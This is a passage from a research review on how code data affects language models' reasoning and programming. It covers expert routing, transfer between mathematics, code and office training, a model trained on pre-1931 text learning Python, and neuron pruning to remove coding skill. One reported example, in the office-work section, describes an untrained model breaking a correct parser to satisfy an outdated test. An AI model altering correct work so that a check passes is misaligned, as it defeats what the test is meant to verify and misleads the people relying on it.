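| Share of indented text | 0.0006 | 0.54 |
| Length | 531 | 2,821 |

Zhao and colleagues replaced part of the mathematics data with these samples and kept the total amount of mathematics the same. The average mathematics score rose by 17.56%, with gains of 47.78% on OlympiadBench, 30.05% on College Math, 23.17% on MATH and 14.51% on MathBench. Scores on the easier tests fell, by 6.29% on GSM8K and 2.00% on CMath, and programming scores fell by about 1%. Zhao and colleagues think that a formal layout hinders the model when a problem is simple enough to solve in a sentence or two.

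This result is promising for anyone who wants good reasoning without code, since an audit found no leftover programs in the samples. But structure may not be the reason for the gains. The selected samples are also more than five times as long as the original data, with more steps in each derivation, so the benefit may come from longer and more complete solutions. The classifier's 97% accuracy doesn't settle this, because it measures how well the classifier tells code from web text, not how well it recognises careful reasoning. A useful control would be mathematics of the same length that the classifier had rejected. The improvements are again relative, and the largest was on OlympiadBench, where the effect of code had differed between the main model and the smaller ones.

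It is also unclear how much of this material is best. Zhao and colleagues tried only one amount and do not claim that more is always better. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar trade-off by training a one-layer model, under a fixed budget, on single facts, such as where one move leads, and on chains that combine several moves. A mixture worked better than either kind alone. When the chains were longer, the best mixture generally had a larger share of single facts, because each chain used more of the budget. By the same logic, a corpus of only long worked solutions might leave a model short of the basic facts that the solutions depend on.

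### What the routing shows

Zhao and colleagues also looked inside the models. They recorded how often the router chose each expert while the model worked on mathematics, programming and general-knowledge questions. They then compared the full-data model with models trained without pure code, without mathematics and without the structured samples. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

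JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = (P + Q)/2.

P and Q are the two models' distributions over experts, and KL(P‖M) is the sum of pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) over all experts. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if the models use no experts in common.

Training without pure code changed the routing considerably for programming questions and somewhat for mathematics questions. Training without the structured samples changed it less. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as mechanistic evidence that code and mathematics interact, and that the structured samples improve reasoning without disturbing the rest of the model.

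The comparison assumes that expert 17 in one model corresponds to expert 17 in another. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) points out that renumbering the experts and the router's outputs together leaves a model's behaviour exactly the same. Suppose one model sends 90% of its tokens to the first of its two experts and 10% to the second, and another model is identical except that the experts' numbers are swapped. Their divergence is 0.53, even though they do the same thing with every token. The numbering in the 2026 models probably matched to some extent, since otherwise removing the structured samples should have changed the routing as much as removing code did. The models may have started from the same random values, which would explain the match. But without two full-data models trained from different random seeds, we don't know how much divergence to expect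 when the data is the same.

Even a real difference in routing does not necessarily mean a difference in ability. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) studied small models that recognise emotions. One design spread its work over 3.25 experts on average and another over 1.88, but their accuracy did not differ significantly.

Concluding that two tasks share mechanisms because they share experts is just as risky. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, prove that tokens with similar internal representations must go to similar experts, because the router is a linear function of those representations. But tokens with quite different representations can also go to the same experts. They also found that different models answering the same mathematics question had about 60% of their expert use in common, no more than for entirely different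 questions. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that different subject areas rely on different neurons within the same expert. Code and mathematics could therefore use the same expert but mostly different neurons within it.

The routing figures also exclude the shared expert and the attention layers, both of which process every token. If code and mathematics do rely on the same parts of the network, much of that overlap could be there. A more direct test would be to switch off the experts that a single model uses most for code and see whether its mathematics gets worse, as Han and colleagues did with individual neurons.

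## 2024–2026: coding, planning and agent work after pretraining

Developers can also add or leave out code after pretraining, during instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. If code at these stages improves other reasoning, leaving it out gives up that improvement, as it might in pretraining. The reverse effect matters just as much to a developer who wants a model that can't program. If training on mathematics or office work improves coding, a model can get better at programming even when the later stages contain no code.

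### Instruction tuning with and without code

In *Unveiling the Impact of Coding Data Instruction Fine-Tuning on Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used an OpenAI model to sort a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots into 10,196 about coding, 1,481 about mathematics and 34,065 about other things. They dropped the mathematics conversations, which might have taught reasoning by themselves, and built three sets of equal size containing 0%, 50% and 100% coding data. They fine-tuned six base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each set. The table shows average accuracy on twelve reasoning tasks.

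| Code share | Llama 1 | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 1.5 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.2 | 26.7 | 41.4 | 42.0 | 42.2 | 22.3 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 29.2 | 42.9 | 43.9 | 44.9 | 23.7 |
| 100% | 27.9 | 30.6 | 42.6 | 52.3 | 47.4 | 30.0 |

Every model did better with code than without it, and five of the six did best on code alone. Zhang and colleagues found that in Llama 1 and Llama 2, the effect depended on the type of reasoning. Scores on symbolic tasks, such as reversing a list or joining the last letters of several words, rose steadily with the share of code. On logical tasks, such as working out family relationships from a story, most of the gain came from raising that share from 0% to 50%. On arithmetic word problems, the best share was 0% or 50%.

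The steadiest gains were therefore on tasks that closely resemble programming. Reversing a list, for example, takes one line of Python, and the tuned models sometimes wrote that line. When the 13-billion-parameter Llama 1 got a question right only after tuning on code, its new answer contained code 36% of the time for symbolic questions, compared with 6% for logic and 7% for arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that most of the corrected answers were in plain text (81% for Llama 1 and 91% for Llama 2), and conclude that the tuning improved reasoning itself. But these figures leave out the questions that the models got wrong only after tuning. A single task can also move the average a lot. The larger Llama 2 improved by 25.6 points at joining first letters, which alone adds 2.1 points to an average of twelve tasks.

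The code in this experiment replaced general conversation, which probably contained little step-by-step problem solving once the mathematics was removed. The experiment therefore shows only that coding examples teach some kinds of reasoning better than ordinary chat does. Worked solutions in another subject might have helped as much as code.

### Reinforcement learning on one subject

One common method of reinforcement learning compares several of the model's answers to the same problem. It gives answer i, with reward rᵢ, the score

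Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r),

where the mean and standard deviation are over all the answers to that problem. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers are right, the right ones score 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. With pass-or-fail rewards, this kind of training can't teach programming to a model that never writes a working program. It can only build on some existing ability.

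Three studies trained models on either mathematics or code and tested them on the other. *Magistral* (2025) describes reasoning models from Mistral, and *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes models that had already learned to reason at length by imitating a larger model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, used both a base model and an instruction-tuned model. In the table, LiveCodeBench is a set of contest programming problems, and AIME is a 30-question mathematics competition.

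| Starting model | Coding, before and after mathematics training | Mathematics, before and after code training |
|---|---|---|
| *Magistral*, 24B | LiveCodeBench: 22.7 → 38.3 | AIME 2024: 32.2 → 49.7 |
| *AceReason-Nemotron*, 7B | LiveCodeBench: 37.6 → 44.4 | AIME 2024: 65.9 → 66.9 |
| Li and colleagues, base, 7B | HumanEval and MBPP: 67.5 → 60.6 | MATH500: 56.4 → 50.8 |
| Li and colleagues, instruction-tuned, 7B | HumanEval and MBPP: 72.9 → 65.8 | MATH500: 69.0 → 72.0 |

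The *Magistral* results show strong transfer between code and mathematics in both directions. Training on code alone raised the LiveCodeBench score by 20.0 points, and training on mathematics alone raised it by 15.6. On AIME, mathematics training added 30.3 points and code training added 17.5. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, code training added much less to the mathematics score, possibly because it came after mathematics training.

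*AceReason-Nemotron* reports that mathematics training improved coding on every programming topic, not only on mathematical problems. The training also did more than make the models more consistent. According to *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), it still improved coding when the model had up to 128 attempts at each problem, and the trained model solved some problems that the original could not.

Training on mathematics can improve programming, and vice versa, even if the two share little knowledge. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) found gains in both directions and attributes them to better use of existing abilities through habits such as planning and reflection. In *Magistral*, the reward rose roughly with the logarithm of answer length. A model that learns to work for longer and check its steps may improve at any hard problem with a definite answer.

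The losses that Li and colleagues found are harder to interpret. After one kind of mathematics training, their base model's score rose from 70.1 to 82.0 on HumanEval and fell from 64.8 to 39.2 on MBPP. Both tests ask for short Python functions, so a change in coding ability is unlikely to explain both results. The MBPP prompts included three solved examples and the HumanEval prompts none, so training may have changed how the model responds to examples. Li and colleagues attribute the base model's losses after code training partly to badly formatted answers, which the grader couldn't read.

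### Code training tested on logic and science

Li and colleagues also tested their code-trained models on logic puzzles. In one type, some islanders always tell the truth and others always lie, and the model has to work out which are which. Code training lowered the base model's score on these puzzles from 17.9 to 13.9 and raised the instruction-tuned model's from 10.1 to 17.6. On grid puzzles, where clues determine who lives in which house, the base model's score rose from 0.3 to 31.2. The instruction-tuned model scored 31.5 before any code training and 32.1 after it, so the base model had probably just learned to give its answer in the expected form.

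A broader study, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025), found more limited transfer between subjects. It trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one of six subjects, then tested them on all six. Science, mathematics and coding scores rose readily after training on other subjects. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting the output of programs improved little without training on the same subject, so practice at writing programs apparently did little to help models predict what a program will do.

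Cheng and colleagues suggest that science, mathematics and code benefit because the models saw so much of them in pretraining, and reinforcement learning draws out what the models had already learned. If so, the gains in science depend more on the base model than on training with code. For each run, they kept the version of the model with the best average over all tests, which tends to make transfer look a little better than it is. Overall, there is some evidence that reinforcement learning on code helps with competition mathematics, but not that it improves reasoning in general.

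### Mathematics as preparation for coding

A fall in coding scores after mathematics training can be misleading. In *Reasoning Curriculum*, Pang, Kong and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages. The models first imitated 10,000 worked mathematics solutions, then did reinforcement learning on mathematics and finally on a mixture of subjects that included code.

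In both models, scores for coding and for predicting program behaviour fell between the first and second stages. Both stages used only mathematics data, so a change of subject can't have caused the fall. Pang and colleagues suspect the models overfitted to mathematics.

The third stage reversed the losses, and the models ended up better at coding than versions that skipped reinforcement learning on mathematics. The Qwen model scored 26.3 on LiveCodeBench and 80.0 on MBPP, compared with 23.2 and 75.8 for the version without the mathematics training. The Llama model scored 64.0 on MBPP, compared with 58.8. Some of this advantage may come from the additional training. However, *AceReason-Nemotron* also found that code training led to much higher final scores when it started from a model already trained on mathematics.

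This matters for keeping a model from programming, because a coding test given straight after mathematics training could show a decline even though the model had become easier to train into a good programmer. Only a test that includes some further training on code would detect that change.

Training on mathematics may also help coding more than training on code helps mathematics. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained small models to pick the best of several proposed answers. Training on mathematics improved their choices between programs, but training on code helped little with mathematics. In *ROSS* (2026), which trains models further on their own answers, the version trained on mathematics improved on every coding test. The version trained on code lost 1.8 points on one mathematics competition and gained 1.6 and 2.7 on two others. If this asymmetry holds up, leaving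 code out of the later stages of training would do little harm to mathematical ability, but it wouldn't stop coding from improving.

A model can do well at competition mathematics and still do poorly at contest programming. *AceReason-Nemotron* compares its 14-billion-parameter model after mathematics training with another model of the same size that was trained to imitate mathematics solutions. The two scored 78.6 and 76.3 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, but 58.9 and 19.3 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Their earlier training also differed, so imitation may not fully explain the programming gap.

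### Planning in prose and planning by program

Suppose a planning problem starts with block C on block A, and block B beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The model may move one block at a time, provided nothing is on top of it. Putting B on C first achieves half the goal but leaves A under both other blocks. The shortest plan is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B.

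A model can write out those three moves, or it can write a program that searches for them. The program would list every arrangement reachable in one move, then in two, and so on until it finds the goal. Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements, but ten blocks have almost 59 million, which a computer can search and a model reasoning in prose can't. A model that can't program would be unable to use the second method, even if it planned just as well in prose. Planning tests therefore need to score the two methods separately.

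No published experiment seems to have varied the amount of code in a model's training data and then measured planning on problems like this one. The closest evidence is still the 2022 comparison by Madaan and colleagues, which used everyday plans and two models that had probably both been trained on code.

Other comparisons between models are weaker evidence because the models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of code. *AgentGen* (2024) reports that training on generated planning tasks helped CodeLlama, a model with extra training on code, and two general models by similar amounts. The general Llama 3 model improved the most, completing 10.0 points more tasks. In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), language models wrote the plans used to train a separate game-playing agent. Plans from a general 32-billion-parameter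 Qwen model produced the most successful agent, ahead of one trained with plans from a coding model of the same size. Neither result suggests that a coding specialist has an advantage at planning.

*AgenticRoboRL* (2026) applied the same training procedure to robot planners that write control code and to planners that call ready-made movement skills, and both improved. On object-handling tasks, the code-writing planners' success rate rose from 39–49% to 67–72%. It remained low on two other groups of tasks, where the model that supplied the training examples rarely succeeded. A robot planner evidently doesn't have to write programs to benefit from this training, though the underlying model may still have learned something useful from code in pretraining.

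Practice at planning can also transfer between tasks even when no code is involved. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four text environments and tested it in the others. The environments were online shopping, household chores, a simulated science laboratory and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck. Training on Sokoban prepared the model for the laboratory better than training on household chores did, even though the chores look much more like laboratory work.

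Liu and colleagues found that transfer was strongest from environments that required long plans and gave the model a lot of information to process. Four environments are too few to establish that pattern. They tested the effect of more information directly by adding irrelevant details to the training environments, which improved transfer, but they didn't vary the difficulty of planning. In their preliminary experiments, scores in unfamiliar environments often fell during training, so some of this success was a smaller drop in scores rather than a gain.

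### Office work that improved coding

Much professional programming also depends on planning. An agent, a model that does a task by using tools and observing the results, has to find the relevant files, decide what to change and check that the change works. *DA-Code* (2024) found that agents writing data-analysis programs did better when people gave them a step-by-step plan. Agents that learn to plan better from other work should therefore become better programmers too.

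In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 office tasks that involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. The model first learned to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, and then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward for each requirement it met. Its success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, which asks agents to fix problems in real software projects, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

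This gain is very unlikely to be luck on this set of problems. According to the paper, the trained model solved 77 problems that the original had failed. Since the net gain was about 42 out of 731, it must have failed about 35 that the original had solved. If training had made no difference, these two numbers should have been about equal, with a standard error of √(77 + 35), or 10.6, for the gap between them. The actual gap is about four times that. However, Ritchie and colleagues trained only one model once, and another run might gain less.

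After training, the model's behaviour was consistent with better planning and checking. It ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%, and added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. In one software task, the original model wrote a correct parser and then broke it to satisfy an outdated test. In one office task, the original model noted that a course was too elementary for a student's timetable but later chose it anyway. The trained model kept to the original requirement in both tasks. Ritchie and colleagues selected such examples from tasks where training had helped, so the examples illustrate the improvement but don't show how common each kind was.

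All four authors work at Surge AI, which has a commercial interest in showing that its training data is valuable, and there seems to be no independent replication. The company's announcement says that none of the tasks involved coding, while the paper says only that none involved software engineering. The difference matters because an agent working with spreadsheets may write short scripts. The model could also have learned good habits by imitating Kimi K2.6, since the comparison doesn't separate the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning.

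A control model trained on an equal amount of software work would show how efficient the office training was. The nearest comparison is *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), in which reinforcement learning on coding tasks raised another model's SWE-Bench Pro score by 4.7 points. The gains are similar, but the models and training budgets differ, so this comparison can't establish that training on office work improves coding as much as training on coding tasks.

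*ROSS* reports a small test in the opposite direction. After training on code, its model's score on a test of using tools over several turns of conversation rose from 46.3 to 49.4. The version trained on mathematics rose from 44.1 to 45.6. Code may be better training for tool use, but the evidence is weak because the two gains differ by only 1.6 points, and mathematics also helped.

Ritchie and colleagues think their model learned from office work to apply knowledge it already had. That knowledge included programming, since the original model could solve a fifth of the SWE-Bench Pro problems. Removing coding tasks from the later stages of training would therefore do little to stop such a model from getting better at programming. A model pretrained without code would have much less programming knowledge to apply, and the same office training might improve its planning without enabling it to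 write a working program.

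## 2021–2026: how models that never saw code learn to program

A model pretrained without code can still learn to program from further training on code or from examples in the prompt. If general ability largely substitutes for experience with code, the model will need very little code, and leaving code out of pretraining will do little to stop it from learning to program. OpenAI researchers first measured this in 2021. A 2026 experiment made the test much stricter by using a model trained on text from before computers existed.

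### What text is worth in Python

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained one set of models only on Python and another on English text first and Python afterwards. They varied the size of the models and the amount of Python over about four orders of magnitude, and measured the loss on Python files that the models had not seen. For each model that started with text, they estimated how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss without the text. They called this quantity the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that it followed a simple law:

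D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

D_F is the amount of Python in the fine-tuning data, and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent vocabulary and position. The exponents α and β set how fast the benefit grows with D_F and N, and k sets its overall size. For transfer from English to Python, the fitted values were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. Hernandez and colleagues measured data in characters, so these constants don't apply to data counted in tokens.

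Take a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, or about 100,000 tokens at three characters each:

D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters

Pretraining on text is therefore worth about 47 million tokens of Python to this model, or 475 times as much Python as it saw. Hernandez and colleagues estimated roughly 1,000 times for the same case from their measured curves, so the law's figure is too low by a factor of about two here.

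With ten times as much Python, D_T grows only 1.5-fold, so the multiplier drops from 475 to 72. Ten times as many parameters raise D_T 2.4-fold, so a larger model gets more out of the same small sample of code. The law holds only while Python is scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues defined as a tenth or less of what the model would need to get within about 1% of its best possible loss. When Python was plentiful, training on text first made the smallest models worse than training on Python alone. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification because the parameters seemed to have become stuck at values that suited English.

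OpenAI's Codex was trained on roughly 159 billion characters of Python. Chen and colleagues expected it to benefit from starting as a GPT-3 model, since the problems it had to solve were written in English. To their surprise, it ended up no better than a model trained on code from scratch, although it learned faster. They suspected that the code dataset was so large that the earlier training on text no longer mattered. The 2021 law is consistent with this, if it holds at that scale. For a model with Codex's 12 billion parameters and that much Python, it predicts that training on text first is equivalent to adding 13 billion characters of Python, or only 8% more.

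Training on text alone did not teach these models to program well. OpenAI started the Codex project because GPT-3 could write simple programs without having been trained to, but GPT-3 solved none of the problems in the HumanEval benchmark. With one attempt per problem, a 12-billion-parameter GPT model also solved none, whereas a 300-million-parameter Codex model solved 13.2%.

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) proposes a newer law that separates two reasons why a model might need a lot of fine-tuning data:

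L(p, f) = (A · p^−α + G) · f^−β + E

L is the loss on the new task after p steps of pretraining and f fine-tuning examples, and E is the loss that no amount of training removes. A, α and β are fitted constants, and the exponents differ from those in the 2021 law. With longer pretraining, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but the transfer gap, G, stays the same. Even after unlimited pretraining, a model needs (G/δ)^(1/β) examples to get within δ of the lowest possible loss. If the gap between ordinary text and code is close to zero, a good enough general model could learn to program from a handful of examples. If the gap is large, better general pretraining soon stops helping, and the model needs more code to improve.

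The amount of code a model needs also depends on how it is trained. Hernandez and colleagues used settings tuned for training on English from scratch, and on their smallest datasets training ended before the learning rate had finished rising. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens, only 4 million of them code, and found that models learned more from such small amounts with a better schedule. The 2021 constants may therefore understate how quickly a model can learn from a little code.

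### Does it help to have seen other languages?

Hernandez and colleagues also pretrained models on an even mixture of English and code in languages other than Python, mainly C, Java and JavaScript. The exponent for model size stayed at 0.38, while k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. For the 40-million-parameter model in the example above, this pretraining is worth 546 million characters of Python, roughly four times the 142 million for text alone. That is a smaller gain than one might expect when half of the pretraining data was code. It also surprised Hernandez and colleagues, who had guessed that the other languages would increase the transferred data more than tenfold when a model sees only a few examples. Their estimate for 300 characters of Python works out at about sevenfold.

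But the "text" models may have seen some code, because their data included a large crawl of the web. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as a model trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text data. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether stray Python explained this by adding 0.3% Python to the text. If the text had already contained that much, the amount of Python a model trained from scratch would need to match the larger models should have doubled. It rose 4.5-fold, and they concluded that most of the original effect was transfer from English.

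That conclusion doesn't quite follow. The added Python was worth 3.5 times its own size, and at that rate, stray Python making up less than 0.1% of the text could have produced the whole effect. It is hard to show that a modern web corpus contains less code than that. A cleaner test needs text written before computer programs existed.

### A model from 1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford ran such a test in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). Talkie is a vintage model, meaning a language model trained only on text from before a historical date. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The team chose that date because American copyright on earlier works had expired. They also trained a modern twin on FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, using the same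 architecture and amount of computation.

Researchers tested whether a vintage model could learn to program from examples by putting several randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt, followed by a problem from HumanEval. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem (pass@100). They tested a series of pairs of vintage and modern models trained with different amounts of computation.

The vintage models did far worse than their web-trained twins, though they improved slowly and steadily with scale. Levine and colleagues published the scores only in a chart whose axis ends at 25%, so even the web-trained models must have failed most of the problems. Every correct program from a vintage model was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt.

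Levine and colleagues' best example is a cipher. The prompt contains a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model has to write the function that decodes it. Talkie copied the encoding line and changed `+ 5` to `- 5`. Levine and colleagues write that this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, since a model trained on text up to 1930 should know that decoding undoes encoding. But the test is lenient, because talkie gets 100 attempts and needs only one success. A model that usually copied the line unchanged and had a 1% chance of swapping the sign on each attempt would still pass 63% of the time, and they don't report how many of talkie's attempts succeeded. HumanEval also has a harder decoding problem, in which the encoder moves the first letter of each group of three to the end, so the decoder has to move the last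 letter to the front. Even Codex solved that one only once in 200 attempts.

Levine and colleagues themselves say the ability has a long way to go before it is notable. The novelist Robin Sloan is blunter in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)* (2026). He points out that a smart person brought forward from the 1930s could learn Python without trouble, and when he asks whether talkie can do the same, he answers "no, it can't, not really". The comparison is a little unfair, because the person would presumably get a textbook, a computer and a few months.

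### How capable is talkie at other things?

A model's failure to program is interesting only if it can do other things. Levine and colleagues report that talkie did about as well as its twin on core language understanding and numeracy, but worse on average across standard tests. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved that average gap. This result is some of the best available evidence that a model can match another on basic language and number tasks while being much worse at programming.

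However, the level they share is not high. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick et al., 2026) compared talkie with the paper's own vintage model, TypewriterLM, and with two web-trained models, OpenAI's GPT-2 XL (2019) and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model (2025). Random guessing scores about 25% on both ARC's science questions and HellaSwag.

| Model | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag | HellaSwag in old-fashioned prose |
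|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, 7B | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| Talkie, 13B | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.6B | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 | 54.0 |

For the last column, Luo and colleagues took questions about timeless activities such as cooking and fishing and had a modern model rewrite them in the style of an earlier century. This nearly closed the gap between talkie and Qwen, mostly because Qwen's score fell by 12 points. Some of talkie's apparent weakness therefore comes from unfamiliarity with modern English, though the rewriting may also have made some questions harder to answer. On science questions, talkie scored well below Qwen but above GPT-2 XL.

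Talkie is thus a fairly weak model by current standards, and one would expect a weak model trained without code to fail at programming. Its failure doesn't show whether a vintage model with the reasoning ability of today's best systems would also fail. Levine and colleagues planned a GPT-3-level model for the summer of 2026. They also estimated that well over a trillion tokens of historical text exist, enough for a model similar to the original ChatGPT. Repeating the coding test at that level would be much more informative.

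Other vintage models are smaller or were trained on less data. TypewriterLM was trained on about two and a half passes through 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918 and lists Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) introduces a vintage model for classical Chinese. Researchers mostly want these models to study history, language and forecasting, and talkie seems to be the only one tested on programming.

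### What separates the twins besides their dates

The modern twin was trained on some code, because FineWeb's pages include code-adjacent text. Much of its lead may therefore come from recalling programs from its training data. The gap is good evidence that experience with code matters, but poor evidence about how well general ability can replace that experience. The right comparison for that would be a third model, trained on modern web text with all code and code-adjacent text removed.

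A general model trained without code would also be much closer to what a developer might build. Its training data would cover what software is, what error messages mean and why people sort lists. Talkie's training data had none of this background, and even the English instructions in HumanEval use words such as "string" in senses that did not exist in 1930. The general model should learn more easily from a prompt than talkie did, so talkie's result probably understates what that model could do.

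Scanning errors also held talkie back. All its text came from paper, and software for reading scanned pages makes many mistakes. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on raw scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on the same texts transcribed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. If talkie's text was about that clean, its 260 billion tokens were equivalent to about 182 billion tokens of human-transcribed text. Since coding scores rose only slowly with scale, that loss is unlikely to explain a large gap by itself. But the efficiency figures are averages over 63 tests, and programming may suffer more than most. A scanned page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* shown in the post contains many stray carets, brackets and quotation marks. One wrong symbol can break a Python program, so a model that has learned to treat symbols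 as scanning errors starts at a disadvantage.

Leakage of later text would have the opposite effect. Talkie knows some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, so its training data must include some documents from after 1930. Luo and colleagues asked the conversational version of talkie about 1,025 events after its cutoff, and it showed some real knowledge of 0.9% of them, compared with 53.3% of events before it. They also traced two leaks in TypewriterLM to library catalogues, which may date every volume of a journal by the year the journal began. A scientific journal founded in 1900 could therefore bring in articles from the 1960s, possibly containing programs. At talkie's launch, Willison (2026) hoped in *Introducing talkie* that the team would later release the training data, which outsiders need to check for leaks. Any leaked code would have raised talkie's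 score, but the score was still low.

Levine and colleagues also point to differences in subject matter. A corpus heavy in newspapers and court decisions contains fewer step-by-step instructions than one built from web pages. A model with a 1930 cutoff trained mainly on mathematics and engineering texts might do better at Python, but nobody seems to have tried this.

### Learning from a manual

Talkie saw a few finished programs in its prompt but had no explanation of the language and could not run code. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) describes an agent that has more help when it must learn an unfamiliar programming language during a task. The agent can open the table of contents of the language's official documentation, read a particular section, or search the whole manual. The search matches by meaning because an agent that doesn't know the language may not use the manual's terms,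 and a model whose training text ends in 1930 would have that problem with nearly every term. The agent then tests its understanding by running code and uses the results to correct its solution.

This method can't show whether general ability replaces experience with code, because the models that use it already know other programming languages. To them, the new language is mostly new names and rules for familiar ideas such as loops and functions. Giving the same manual and tools to a model that has never seen a program would be a far better test than giving it a handful of examples. But the model would have to be good enough to use them, and talkie probably isn't.

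### Training talkie to fix software

Further training gave a very different result from prompting. To make *talkie-1930-coder*, published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, ricdomolm trained talkie on 100,000 records of coding agents working on software problems. The model then attempted 446 problems from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix real faults in Python projects. It solved between 16 and 23 of them in each of five runs, an average of 4.5%. After the same training, the modern twin (*talkie-web-coder*) solved 31, 23 and 23 in three runs, an average of 5.8%.

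The vintage model reached nearly four-fifths of its twin's score, even though it started with no concept of a computer program. The remaining difference is about 1.9 standard errors, counting only variation between runs, so it could be chance. The training was substantial, however, at about a billion tokens if each of the eight chips processed one full sequence per step. That is far more than fits in a prompt, but only 0.4% of what talkie had been trained on before.

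The 2021 law also predicts a small gap at this stage. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 3 billion characters of Python, it gives a total of 9.7 billion effective characters after pretraining on text and 14.9 billion after pretraining on half text and half code. Code makes up much less than half of the twin's web pages, which would narrow the gap further. The comparison is rough because the records mix code with English and commands, and the law may not hold for so much data.

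The two models may also have scored alike because both were too weak for earlier experience to matter. *mini-coder* (Olmedo, 2025) fine-tuned modern Qwen models on 400,000 such records. The 1.7-billion-parameter version then solved 18.6% of SWE-bench Verified, and the 4-billion-parameter version solved 26.8%. The Qwen models had four times as many records as talkie and its twin, which probably explains some of their advantage, but much of it must come from their better pretraining, which included a great deal of code. Before fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 4.0%, about the same as talkie after fine-tuning.

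A more sensitive comparison would train talkie and its twin on much less code and test them on short, simple exercises. Under the 2021 law, having seen code before helps most when a model is given little new code, and a difference between the two models would be easier to detect on simple exercises.

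## 2024: cutting coding ability out of a finished model

A developer whose model can already program might try to remove that ability instead of training a new model without code. If the neurons that handle code do little else, deleting them should leave the model's other abilities mostly intact. Pochinkov and Schoots tested this in *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) with a method they call selective pruning. They wanted a way to remove dangerous skills, and chose coding as the test case because it is a powerful skill with plenty of data and little risk to study.

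### Choosing which neurons to delete

A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given token. Most activations are close to zero, so Pochinkov and Schoots took large ones as a sign that a neuron is contributing something. They defined the importance of neuron n on a dataset D as its mean absolute activation,

importance(D, n) = (1/|D|) Σ |z(d)|,

where z(d) is the activation at token d and |D| is the number of tokens. Each neuron's score compares its importance on the forget set with its importance on the retain set:

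score(n) = importance(forget, n) / (importance(retain, n) + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The forget set was code from GitHub. The retain set was the Pile, a large collection of general text, without the part labelled as GitHub.

Suppose neuron A has activations of 0, 0.8, 0 and 1.6 on four tokens of code, and 0, 0, −0.4 and 0 on four tokens of general text. Its importance (mean absolute activation) is 0.6 on code and 0.1 on text, so its score is the ratio of the two, 6. Neuron B has an importance of 0.9 on code and 0.6 on text, for a score of 1.5. A is removed first, even though B responds more strongly to code, because B also responds strongly to general text. One weakness of the score is that it ignores how much the model's output depends on a neuron. A neuron with an importance of 0.01 on code and 0.001 on text would score 10 and be removed before A, though losing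 it would probably change almost nothing.

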